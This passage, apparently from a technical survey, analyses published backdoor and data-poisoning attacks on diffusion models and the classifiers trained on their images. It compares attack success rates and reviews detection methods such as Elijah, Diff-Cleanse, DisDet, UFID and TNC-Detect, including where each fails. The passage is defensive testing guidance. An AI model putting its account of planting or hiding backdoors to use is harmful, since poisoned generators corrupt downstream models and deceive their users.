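Narcissus lost more than a third of its ASR. These experiments measured the final ASR but didn't count triggers, so we can't tell whether the diffusion model left the trigger out of many images or reproduced it in a form the classifier learned less from. A fourth trigger, LC (label-consistent), had an ASR of 36.18% by direct poisoning and 14.13% through generated images when half the class was poisoned. LC was weak even without a diffusion model, so the model only partly explains the 14.13%.

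Lu and colleagues do not report the attack success rate of the clean control, so the low figures are harder to interpret. A classifier with 94% accuracy mislabels 6% of images. If these errors are spread evenly across the other nine classes, it gives the target label to less than 1% of images from other classes. By that standard 14.13% would be a real effect, but the estimate applies only to unaltered images. A pattern like Narcissus is designed to resemble the target class, so a clean classifier might quite often give the target label to images that contain it.

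Clean accuracy did not reveal the attack. Classifiers trained on the mixed sets scored between 94.15% and 94.58%, compared with 93.8% for one trained only on clean real images. Lu and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved or improved, but the mixed sets are twice as large, so a fair comparison would use a mixed set from a clean diffusion model.

They also describe image quality as stable. FID was stable, but the Inception Score was higher for the poisoned models, ranging up to 16.01 for the SIG model, compared with 10.03 for the clean model. This score is high when a standard classifier recognises each picture confidently and the pictures vary. A higher score normally counts as better, so a user might welcome the change, but a tester should investigate any large difference from the control.

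The attack's success also depends on the classifier. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues froze the image encoder of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and trained only a final layer on 2,000 generated pictures per class, with no real photographs. The ASR was 73.91% for Narcissus, 64.51% for COMBAT and 60.28% for SIG, the reverse of the order in the table. The generators were again diffusion models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, so a difference in trigger rates probably doesn't explain the reversal. Perhaps CLIP's frozen features don't capture SIG's faint wave well.

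This experiment includes a clean control for accuracy. Clean generated pictures raised CLIP's accuracy from 71.57% to 82.95%, and poisoned ones raised it to between 81.55% and 81.74%, so a user who trained on the poisoned pictures would still get most of the accuracy gain.

### When the trigger appears and the classifier ignores it

Pan and colleagues got much lower ASRs from diffusion models that reproduced their triggers very well. They trained some ResNet-50 classifiers on the mislabelled, poisoned photographs and others on the same number of generated pictures. Besides the square and Hello Kitty, they used WaNet, a trigger that bends the image slightly. The poison rates are shares of the whole training set.

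| Dataset and trigger | Direct ASR, 1% | Generated ASR, 1% | Direct ASR, 5% | Generated ASR, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 87.1% | 0.7% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| ImageNette, Hello Kitty | 64.6% | 1.4% | 96.3% | 10.4% |
| ImageNette, WaNet | 95.7% | 1.7% | 99.8% | 3.4% |
| Caltech15, square | 95.5% | 1.3% | 99.8% | 9.6% |
| Caltech15, Hello Kitty | 83.0% | 47.7% | 95.9% | 64.8% |
| Caltech15, WaNet | 90.0% | 29.6% | 99.8% | 52.4% |

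Pan and colleagues attribute the low figures to what the generated pictures show. At a 1% poison rate, most generated pictures with the trigger match their label. They argue that a picture labelled "garbage truck" that shows a garbage truck with a square on it does little harm, because the label is right. They suggest using a lightly poisoned diffusion model to clean a dataset.

But all the poisoned pictures in Data-Chain Backdoor have correct labels, and classifiers trained on them still learn backdoors. The triggers probably explain the difference. When a truck is visible, a classifier can get the label right without using the square. SIG, Narcissus and COMBAT come from research on attacks that leave the labels correct, so their designers had to make triggers that a classifier would learn even when it didn't need them to get the label right.

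The explanation also fits poorly at a 5% poison rate. On ImageNette, pictures with the square and the wrong content made up 33.8% of the output for the target prompt, almost the same as the 33.0% in the training data. Yet the ASR was 55.6% with generated pictures and 99.4% with direct poisoning.

On Caltech15, the classifier's ASR was only 9.6%, even though the square appeared in 90.4% of the pictures generated for the target prompt, up from 42.9% in training. Both the square and the wrong content appeared in 52.8% of the generated pictures. If the classifier's training pictures had a similar make-up, they included a higher proportion of mislabelled squares than the directly poisoned classifier's training pictures did.

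Some other difference must be the cause. The drawn squares may be blurred or slightly out of place, so the classifier may have learned to recognise something other than the clean square in the test images. Or squares may have appeared in pictures of other classes. A tester could check the first possibility by pasting the original square over each drawn one and retraining the classifier. If the ASR recovers, flaws in the drawn squares were the problem.

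A user who followed the cleaning suggestion would also lose accuracy. With the square trigger at a 5% poison rate, clean accuracy fell from 99.4% to 94.4% on ImageNette and from 99.7% to 89.2% on Caltech15. It is unclear how much of this drop comes from poisoning and how much from replacing photographs with generated images, because there is no classifier trained on a clean model's pictures for comparison.

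### Why fine-tuning weakens the attack

Few people train a diffusion model from scratch. Lu and colleagues report that fine-tuning a public model takes about a twentieth of the computing time per class, although they ran the two on different hardware. So they also tried to plant the backdoor by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on photographs of ten ImageNet classes. Plain fine-tuning on the poisoned images gave an attack success rate (ASR) of only 2.5%.

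They name three causes:

- **Prior training.** The public model has already learned from a vast collection of images what each subject looks like without the trigger, and a short fine-tuning run changes this only a little.
- **Compression.** For a 256 × 256 picture, Stable Diffusion's encoder reduces 196,608 colour values to 4,096 numbers, which can destroy a faint pattern before the diffusion model sees it.
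- **Smoothing.** Denoising can remove a faint trigger along with the noise, and Lu and colleagues report that their triggers were easier to see early in sampling than in the finished picture.

Independent evidence supports the last two. In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) generated images with invisible watermarks, trained a second model on them, and looked for the watermarks in its output. In models that work on compressed images, the watermarks disappeared, either in the encoder or when training added and removed noise. They could carry over in models that work directly on pixels. Meintz and colleagues conclude that compression is the main reason for the loss.

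This fits the contrast between the CIFAR-10 models, which work on pixels, and Stable Diffusion. But those experiments also differ in image size, subject matter and prior training, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each cause contributes. Compression also doesn't stop every trigger, since Pan and colleagues' bold square went through the same kind of encoder and appeared in 73.4% of the pictures.

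To measure the effect of compression separately, a tester can pass triggered photographs through the encoder and decoder, with no diffusion in between, and train a classifier on the results. A low ASR would mean that compression alone can make the trigger ineffective. If the ASR stays high, the trigger loses its effect at a later stage. The answer may differ for flow-based generators. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* notes that they predict a velocity instead of noise, and nobody knows whether this helps or hinders a backdoor's spread.

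The fine-tuning results are also biased in the attacker's favour. Lu and colleagues tested the classifiers with slightly stronger triggers than the diffusion models were trained on, to get more stable results. The original triggers might have done worse. A clean control would also need the stronger triggers, because a stronger pattern is more likely to confuse any classifier.

### When the trigger leaks into other classes

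An attack can fail even when the diffusion model reproduces the trigger perfectly, because the model may draw the trigger on every image. This happened when Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on poisoned pictures of golf balls. A classifier trained on the model's output had an attack success rate of 0.2%.

The classifier can use the trigger only if it helps to predict the label. Suppose that there are k equal classes, and that the trigger appears in a share a of the target-class pictures and a share b of the pictures in each other class. Among pictures with the trigger, the share that carry the target label is

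a / (a + (k − 1) · b)

With ten classes, a = 0.9 and b = 0.02, the share of triggered images that have the target label is 0.9/1.08, or 83%, so the trigger strongly predicts that label. If b is also 0.9, the share is 10%, which is no better than guessing. Adding the same number of clean photographs to each class in the training set changes neither figure, because the photographs contain no triggers.

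A tester who generated only target-class pictures would measure a trigger rate of 90% in both cases. Even a small amount of leakage matters, because it comes from every other class at once. At b = 0.1, the trigger appears nine times as often in the target class as in any other class, but only half of the pictures containing it carry the target label. The trigger still helps predict the label, but a classifier gains less from relying on it.

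The fine-tuning set in the golf-ball experiment contained no clean pictures of other subjects, so the model learned to produce the trigger without learning to limit it to golf balls.

### Forcing the losses apart

Lu and colleagues' fine-tuning method includes a term that pushes apart the losses on a clean image and its stamped copy. This term acts in the early, noisy part of generation, and a second term acts in the late part. The attack success rate was 46.5% with both terms and 38.7% without them.

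Without the added terms that force a gap in loss, the model's pictures still gave a classifier a 38.7% ASR, far above the 2.5% of plain fine-tuning, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the method. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a backdoor needs a difference in loss, or that equal losses are reassuring. A tester who treated the lack of a forced gap as a sign of safety would have passed this model.

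The experiment also doesn't show that a backdoor works when the losses are equal. Even after removing the term that widens the gap between them, a gap could arise during ordinary training. Testing for equality would require measuring the paired losses of both models at each noise level and comparing them with the attack success rates (ASRs).

Lu and colleagues removed the early and late terms together, so the 7.8-point difference can't be attributed to the loss gap alone. Measuring how much of it is due to chance would require repeated training runs. An attacker added the terms on purpose, so their effect is weak evidence of how losses behave in an attack that only adds images to a dataset. The loss decomposition still applies to that kind of attack, so a small trigger can leave the average loss almost unchanged.

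### A noise-trigger backdoor that reaches the classifier

Noise-trigger attacks seem unsuited to corrupting a classifier, because the user generates its training pictures from ordinary noise. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) make this objection to most earlier work. They argue that a backdoor that needs special noise has little practical value, however reliably it works in the laboratory, because an attacker can't choose the starting noise on a victim's own computer.

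The objection is fair for a downloaded model that a user runs privately. Tests with triggered noise are still useful, because a model that turns a particular noise pattern into the attacker's target has been tampered with, whether or not anyone can exploit it.

Aiken and colleagues trained diffusion models to respond to a small noise pattern by producing a magenta square in the image, but only for one class and during part of the sampling process. The square is the diffusion model's target, but it becomes the trigger for any classifier trained on the generated images.

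A small pattern can probably also arise in ordinary noise by chance. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images, models with a 4 × 4 noise pattern produced the square in about 15% of images generated from ordinary noise, compared with about 1% for models with an 8 × 8 pattern.

They tested three versions of the attack:

- **Same-class:** the pictures show the requested class, with the square added.
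- **One-to-one:** a request for one class produces pictures of one other class with the square, and the trigger should confuse the classifier only between those two.
- **All-to-one:** a request for one class can produce any class with the square, and the classifier should give that one label to every image with the trigger.

The models filled in a masked region of an existing image. The datasets were CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CALISA, a new set of Canadian and US signs. The table gives the share of attacked-class pictures that contain the square when generated from ordinary noise and from triggered noise, followed by the ASR of a ResNet-50 classifier on test images.

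| Dataset and attack | DDPM: ordinary | DDPM: triggered | DDPM: ASR | DDIM: ordinary | DDIM: triggered | DDIM: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-to-one | 28.5% | 29.7% | 90.6% | 18.0% | 92.2% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10, same-class | 8.8% | 14.3% | 96.5% | 10.2% | 97.7% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 15.0% | 20.3% | 95.0% | 11.7% | 98.4% | 69.4% |
| GTSRB, one-to-one | 22.3% | 23.6% | 80.3% | 21.9% | 29.7% | 98.5% |
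| GTSRB, same-class | 11.5% | 14.1% | 28.4% | 10.9% | 72.7% | 17.6% |
| GTSRB, all-to-one | 6.2% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 7.8% | 81.2% | 79.0% |
| CALISA, one-to-one | 2.7% | 2.7% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 50.8% | 53.8% |
| CALISA, same-class | 11.7% | 17.4% | 64.4% | 13.3% | 71.9% | 28.6% |
| CALISA, all-to-one | 18.4% | 23.0% | 86.9% | 14.8% | 75.8% | 96.5% |

The backdoor was specific to the attacked class. The square appeared in at most 0.3% of the other classes' pictures when sampling started from ordinary noise, and in up to 11.7% when it started from triggered noise and used DDIM, the faster sampler. In earlier GTSRB trials, the square also appeared in pictures of the class that the attack used for its target images. Aiken and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

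With the DDPM sampler, adding the noise pattern often made little difference. DDPM adds fresh noise at nearly every step, which may erase a small pattern in the starting noise. A tester who compared only ordinary and triggered noise might conclude that the CIFAR-10 one-to-one model had no backdoor, although more than a quarter of its ordinary pictures contained the square. With DDIM, the pattern raised the rate from 18.0% to 92.2%. BadDiffusion, by contrast, worked with the standard sampler and mostly failed with DDIM.

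The trigger rate did not predict the classifier's behaviour well. With DDPM, the same-class attack put the square in 8.8%, 11.5% and 11.7% of the pictures on the three datasets, and the ASRs were 96.5%, 28.4% and 64.4%. The CALISA one-to-one model drew the square in only 2.7% of its pictures, yet the ASR was 100%. Aiken and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures for each of the 40 classes, so about 27 pictures out of 40,000 were enough for the attack to work. A bright magenta square is unusually easy for a classifier to learn, and a subtler trigger might need to appear in many more pictures.

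The same-class attack had the lowest ASR on both traffic-sign datasets, while the order of the one-to-one and all-to-one attacks changed between samplers. In the same-class attack, the pictures match their labels, so the classifier can learn from the sign without relying on the square, much as it can with Pan and colleagues' truck images. In the other two attacks, the sign contradicts the label, so the square is the best available clue to the label.

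These experiments include a clean control, which the CIFAR-10 tests in Data-Chain Backdoor lack. With DDPM, the control classifiers' ASRs were 11.6% on CIFAR-10, 3.9% on GTSRB and 2.5% on CALISA. With DDIM, they were slightly lower. These rates are close to the floors for 10, 43 and 40 classes, which are 10%, 2.3% and 2.5% if target-class images stay in the test. The backdoored classifiers' ASRs were far higher in nearly every case.

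Clean accuracy fell by at most 4.7 percentage points compared with the same controls. The paper's text reports a drop of about 12% on CIFAR-10, possibly relative to a classifier trained on real photographs. It also describes the change in FID as negligible, but FID on GTSRB was worse by 4.6 to 6.3 with four other fast samplers, a difference that a tester with a clean control would notice.

The one-to-one attack didn't work as intended, even with an ASR of 100%. The trigger should have affected only one class, but the classifiers also mislabelled images of unrelated classes that carried the square. Aiken and colleagues concede that their method isn't yet suitable for one-to-one attacks on classifiers. The training data contained no correctly labelled images of unrelated signs with the square, so the classifier had no examples from which to learn the exception. For such an attack, a tester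 should also stamp the trigger on images from the classes it isn't meant to affect and measure how many keep their correct labels.

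## When no trigger appears, or the trigger is unknown

If a tester generates pictures from ordinary noise and finds no trigger, this suggests that the pattern they looked for is rare or absent for the prompts and settings tested. The model may still have a backdoor. Another prompt may bring out the trigger, the detector may have missed it, or the backdoor may activate only when the starting noise contains the trigger.

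### Causes of a false negative

The simplest reason for a trigger not to appear is a wrong prompt. In Lu and colleagues' CLIP experiment, the target class was aeroplanes for SIG and COMBAT but horses for Narcissus. A tester who generated only aeroplanes would probably have found no trigger in the Narcissus model.

If the model has a fixed list of classes, the tester can sample all of them. Many models that use guidance can also generate pictures without a label, and these pictures draw on every class. If one of ten equal classes always carries the trigger, about 10% of the unlabelled pictures should show it. A text-to-image model has no complete list of prompts, so the tester has to start with the subjects in the fine-tuning data or those that users are most likely to request. If no trigger appears, that result applies only to the prompts tried.

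A trigger may also be too rare to appear in the sample. If no picture shows the trigger, a larger sample from the same prompt can rule out lower trigger rates. Raising the guidance weight may help too, since stronger guidance made the trigger appear more often in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

A detector that finds bold triggers may miss faint ones. To learn where it fails, the tester can paste copies of the trigger into images, making them increasingly faint, blurry or out of place. If the detector misses the trigger at half strength, finding none in the generated samples rules out only stronger versions.

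Fine-tuning experiments by Lu and colleagues suggested that compression and denoising can both blur a trigger. The tester can imitate this blurring by passing stamped photographs through the model's encoder and decoder, or by adding noise to them and letting the model remove it. If the detector no longer finds the trigger in the blurred copies, the tester should retrain the detector on them. If the encoder has erased the trigger completely, the diffusion model could not have learned it.

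None of these checks helps with a noise-trigger backdoor, which is meant to stay hidden in ordinary samples. A tester who suspects a particular trigger can test it directly by adding it to the starting noise and running the controls described earlier.

### Inspecting unfinished images

When the finished pictures look clean, the tester can look at earlier stages of sampling. At any step, the rearranged forward-process formula given earlier turns the predicted noise into an estimate of the finished picture. Early estimates are blurred because many pictures are still possible and the best estimate is their average. Averaging preserves a pattern that occupies the same place in all of those pictures but blurs outlines and textures that vary. A faint trigger may therefore be easier to see in a smooth early estimate than against the detail of a finished photograph.

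The first version of the Data-Chain Backdoor paper reports a similar effect, "Early-Stage Trigger Manifestation", in which the trigger is much more visible in the noisy intermediate images than in the final one. Lu and colleagues used DDIM to generate target-class pictures from a clean CIFAR-10 model and from models poisoned with SIG, Narcissus and COMBAT, and showed the results for 1, 3, 5, 10, 30 and 50 steps. They report that trigger patterns were visible in the poisoned models at steps 3 and 5, while the subject was still crude, and faded as the pictures became more natural. The clean model showed only unstructured noise at the early steps.

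Their explanation is that the network learns coarse patterns first at high noise and later blends the trigger into the details to keep the picture realistic. Averaging could be a simpler explanation. The trigger could stay equally strong throughout and become harder to see only because the background gains detail.

The evidence is weak either way, because it consists of one figure with no measurement of how visible the trigger was. The description also doesn't make clear whether the columns show successive points in one 50-step run or separate runs of different lengths. A three-step run ends with a crude finished picture, which isn't the same as the third step of a longer run. The abstract of the revised paper drops the claim.

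A tester who knows the trigger could settle the matter by measuring how closely the estimated image at each step matches it, over several hundred seeds, in both the suspect model and a clean control. The first sampling step is unreliable for this because, on the schedule of Ho and colleagues, converting the predicted noise into an image multiplies any error by about 157 at step 1000, compared with about 10 at step 670.

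### Searching a model for a trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can search for a pattern that makes the model behave abnormally. An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, do this by optimisation, using a trace that noise-trigger attacks can leave in the network's predictions. At the noisiest step, a BadDiffusion network predicts the noise plus about half of the trigger. Elijah looks for a pattern τ with the same property:

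average of ε_θ(ε + τ, T) over many noise images ε ≈ 0.5 · τ

The algorithm starts from random values between 0 and 1, measures how much the two sides differ, and adjusts τ to bring them closer. For a DDPM, it repeats the measurement and adjustment 100 times. It uses only the first sampling step, so it doesn't need to generate any images during the search.

An and colleagues chose the factor 0.5 by trying values from 0 to 1 on some of their models. The BadDiffusion formula explains why 0.5 suits that attack, but not why it should suit TrojDiff, whose network learns to predict the noise alone. A blank pattern would also satisfy the condition, since both sides would be close to zero. The outcome may therefore depend on where the search starts and when it stops.

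The auditor then generates 16 pictures from noise with the recovered pattern added and computes two measures. One is the average difference between pairs of pictures, which is small if the model keeps producing the same target. The other is total variation, the amount by which neighbouring pixels differ, which is high for noisy pictures. Backdoored models usually score low on both.

An and colleagues tried two ways of using these scores to decide whether a model was backdoored. One was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, trained on clean models and on models backdoored with a different attack. The other used only clean models and set a threshold that 5% of them would fail. They tested 151 clean models and 296 with BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion backdoors. The random forest detected backdoors with 98.4% to 100% accuracy, and a threshold on either measure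 did so with 92.0% to 100% accuracy.

Elijah needs full access to the network but no images. Its false alarms matter more than its accuracy suggests, because An and colleagues held back only a fifth of their clean models, about 30, for testing. If 1% of the models in a public collection had backdoors, and Elijah caught all of them while wrongly flagging 5% of clean models, it would flag 10 backdoored models and about 50 clean ones out of every 1,000. Only about one flagged model in six would have a backdoor.

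The auditor should therefore look at the 16 pictures. If they all show the same recognisable image, and ordinary noise never produces it, that is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than a low score. The recovered pattern doesn't have to match the attacker's trigger; An and colleagues found that it usually differed.

The search can also use finished pictures instead of predicted noise. In *Diff-Cleanse*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) adjust a candidate trigger to make the model's outputs as similar as possible. They measure similarity by comparing features that a pretrained image encoder extracts from each picture.

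A loss of diversity alone isn't a reliable sign of a backdoor, because some patterns make even a clean model's outputs alike. Jiang and colleagues call these patterns natural triggers and report that they typically produce images people can't interpret, such as random noise or a plain black picture. The black images that clean DDPMs produced in the UIBDiffusion experiments may be an example.

Diff-Cleanse therefore adds a penalty for pictures with very high or very low entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are. The penalty raised detection accuracy to at least 97%, from 65% for BadDiffusion, 51% for VillanDiffusion and 75% for TrojDiff. However, it could make the search miss a backdoor whose target is a blank picture.

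The method flags a model when at least half of the pictures are near-duplicates. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. Like An and colleagues, they assume full access to the model, and detection requires no real images. They don't report false alarms separately, but the overall accuracy is high enough that there can only have been a few.

They also tested Elijah on their models. In the table, "trigger success" is the share of pictures that show the attacker's target when the recovered trigger is added to the noise.

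| Attack and model | Elijah: accuracy | Elijah: trigger success | Diff-Cleanse: accuracy | Diff-Cleanse: trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 56% | 100% | 90% |
| BadDiffusion, faces | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, fast samplers, CIFAR-10 | 62% | 9% | 97% | 83% |
| VillanDiffusion, fast samplers, faces | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| VillanDiffusion, NCSN | 100% | 12% | 100% | 88% |
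| VillanDiffusion, compressed images of faces | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDiff, fixed image | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An and colleagues had reported 100% accuracy on all their VillanDiffusion models, including those that work on compressed images. An independent test would be useful, because each team trained or collected its own models and Jiang and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own. Even where Elijah's accuracy was 100%, in some cases the trigger it recovered never produced the target. An auditor would then have a suspicious score but no generated image to confirm it.

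Neither search is suited to a trigger that appears in images generated from ordinary noise, because both look for a pattern in the starting noise that changes the output, and an image-trigger attack doesn't plant one. Jiang and colleagues exclude attacks like Pan and colleagues' and suggest checking the text encoder or the distribution of generated images instead.

### Screening inputs one at a time

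Other methods check whether a single input contains a trigger. A company that runs a model for customers could use them to block triggered requests. They are less useful to an auditor with a downloaded model, because they won't reveal a backdoor unless someone supplies the trigger.

*DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) needs the least compute of these methods because it doesn't run the model. It tests whether the starting noise looks Gaussian by counting how many of its values fall into each of 50 ranges and comparing the counts with those for standard Gaussian noise. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Genuine Gaussian noise also scores above zero by chance, so *DisDet* sets the threshold at the average score for clean noise plus three standard deviations.

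At CIFAR-10's image size, clean noise scored 0.031 on average with a standard deviation of 0.012, which gives a threshold of 0.067. Noise with TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger scored 0.183, and noise with BadDiffusion's eyeglasses trigger scored 0.269. The test detected every triggered input on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of faces, and it wrongly flagged about 0.2% of clean inputs.

These triggers cover much of the image. Sui and colleagues did not study patch triggers separately, and small patches change few values, so the perfect detection rate may not hold for them. The test is also useless when the company draws the starting noise itself.

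*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) checks the output instead. It adds a little fresh noise to the input several times, generates a picture from each version, and measures how similar the pictures are on average. High similarity suggests a trigger, because a trigger should survive the small changes and keep producing the target, whereas a clean input should produce varied pictures. For text prompts, the method appends unrelated phrases such as "Iron Man". Four variations were enough for stable results.

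To use UFID, an auditor only needs to submit inputs, see the resulting images, and have a few clean examples for setting the threshold. Against TrojDiff and BadDiffusion, UFID caught 89% to 95% of triggered inputs, and 90% to 97% of the inputs it flagged were triggered. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, the average CIFAR-10 figures imply that UFID wrongly flagged about 7% of the clean ones. Results were worse for text-to-image attacks, where 8% to 27% of flagged prompts were clean. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when the target images are as varied as normal ones.

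The choice of sampler may also affect the false-alarm rate. The noise-trigger tests used DDPMs, whose random sampling steps produce varied pictures regardless of the starting noise. With a deterministic sampler, a tiny change to clean starting noise may barely change the picture, and UFID could wrongly flag the model as backdoored. An auditor should measure the false-alarm rate with the same sampler that the model's users run.

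*Backdoor Sentinel* uses data from the sampling process and doesn't require the model's weights. The company gives the auditor a log of the noise predicted at each step, along with 500 clean examples for comparison. The detector, TNC-Detect, computes the mean squared error between predictions at neighbouring steps. The predictions change smoothly with a clean prompt, but with a triggered prompt they tend to jump when sampling shifts towards the attacker's target.

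From the clean examples, the auditor calculates the average change μ_t at each step and its standard deviation σ_t. The detector flags a prompt if the change exceeds

μ_t + k_t · σ_t

at any monitored step. The multiplier k_t runs from 2.5 at the steps where clean prompts vary most to 6 where they vary least. A fixed multiplier of 3 would cause more false alarms, because every additional step is another chance to exceed the limit. With 30 independent, normally distributed steps, it would flag about 4% of clean prompts.

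The paper compares TNC-Detect with UFID on five text-to-image attacks. The personalised attack teaches the model a new subject from a few images. If half the prompts contain a trigger, guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Attack | UFID: accuracy | TNC-Detect: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 50.9% | 93.8% |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 58.9% | 91.2% |
| EvilEdit | 54.2% | 74.4% |
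| VillanDiffusion | 91.9% | 96.2% |
| Personalised attack | 66.7% | 74.9% |
| Average | 64.5% | 86.1% |

UFID did well only against VillanDiffusion, which produces nearly the same picture every time. BadT2I and EvilEdit usually change only part of the picture, so their outputs still vary. TNC-Detect also had trouble with EvilEdit and the personalised attack. These results are accuracies, which combine missed triggers with false alarms, so they don't show how many clean prompts each detector would block.

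The clean examples must use the same guidance weight as the prompt under test. Detection became much worse when the researchers kept their baseline at a weight of 7.5 and changed the weight used for generation, but it recovered when the two matched. Accuracy also fell on newer models, to an average of 78.5% on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion 3 predicts velocity rather than noise, so the researchers compared successive images instead and reached 81.1% accuracy on the two BadT2I attacks.

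Later attacks have weakened some of these tests, DisDet in particular, so a pass is less reassuring if the attacker may have known about the test.

DisDet, UFID and TNC-Detect are all unlikely to detect a trigger that appears in images generated from ordinary noise. The starting noise is Gaussian, so DisDet would find nothing unusual in it. UFID would receive varied pictures of trucks that share a small patch. TNC-Detect might register a change when the patch forms, but a small patch hardly affects an error averaged over the whole image. If the clean examples include the poisoned class, they will also contain the trigger.

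### Looking for an unknown trigger in ordinary samples

An auditor who suspects an image-trigger attack but doesn't know the pattern can compare the suspect model's pictures with those of a clean control, prompt by prompt. None of the five methods does this, and the checks below are untested suggestions.

If the trigger always sits in the same place, comparing the average picture from each model may reveal it. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and vary between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 1,000 pictures from each model, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.022 at each pixel. A white patch that replaces mid-grey in 10% of the suspect's pictures shifts the average by 0.1, more than four standard errors. Fine-tuning can also change the average, but usually not in a small area with sharp edges.

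Averaging won't reveal a pattern whose position changes from image to image. To find one, the auditor can train a classifier to distinguish the suspect model's images from the control model's, then examine which parts of the images it relies on. The classifier may pick up harmless differences in colour or style, so the auditor should also test how well such a classifier can distinguish images from two clean models that differ only in their random starting points.

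Any pattern found this way is only a suspected trigger. The auditor should count how often it appears in a fresh set of pictures, because a count from the pictures that first suggested it will be too high.
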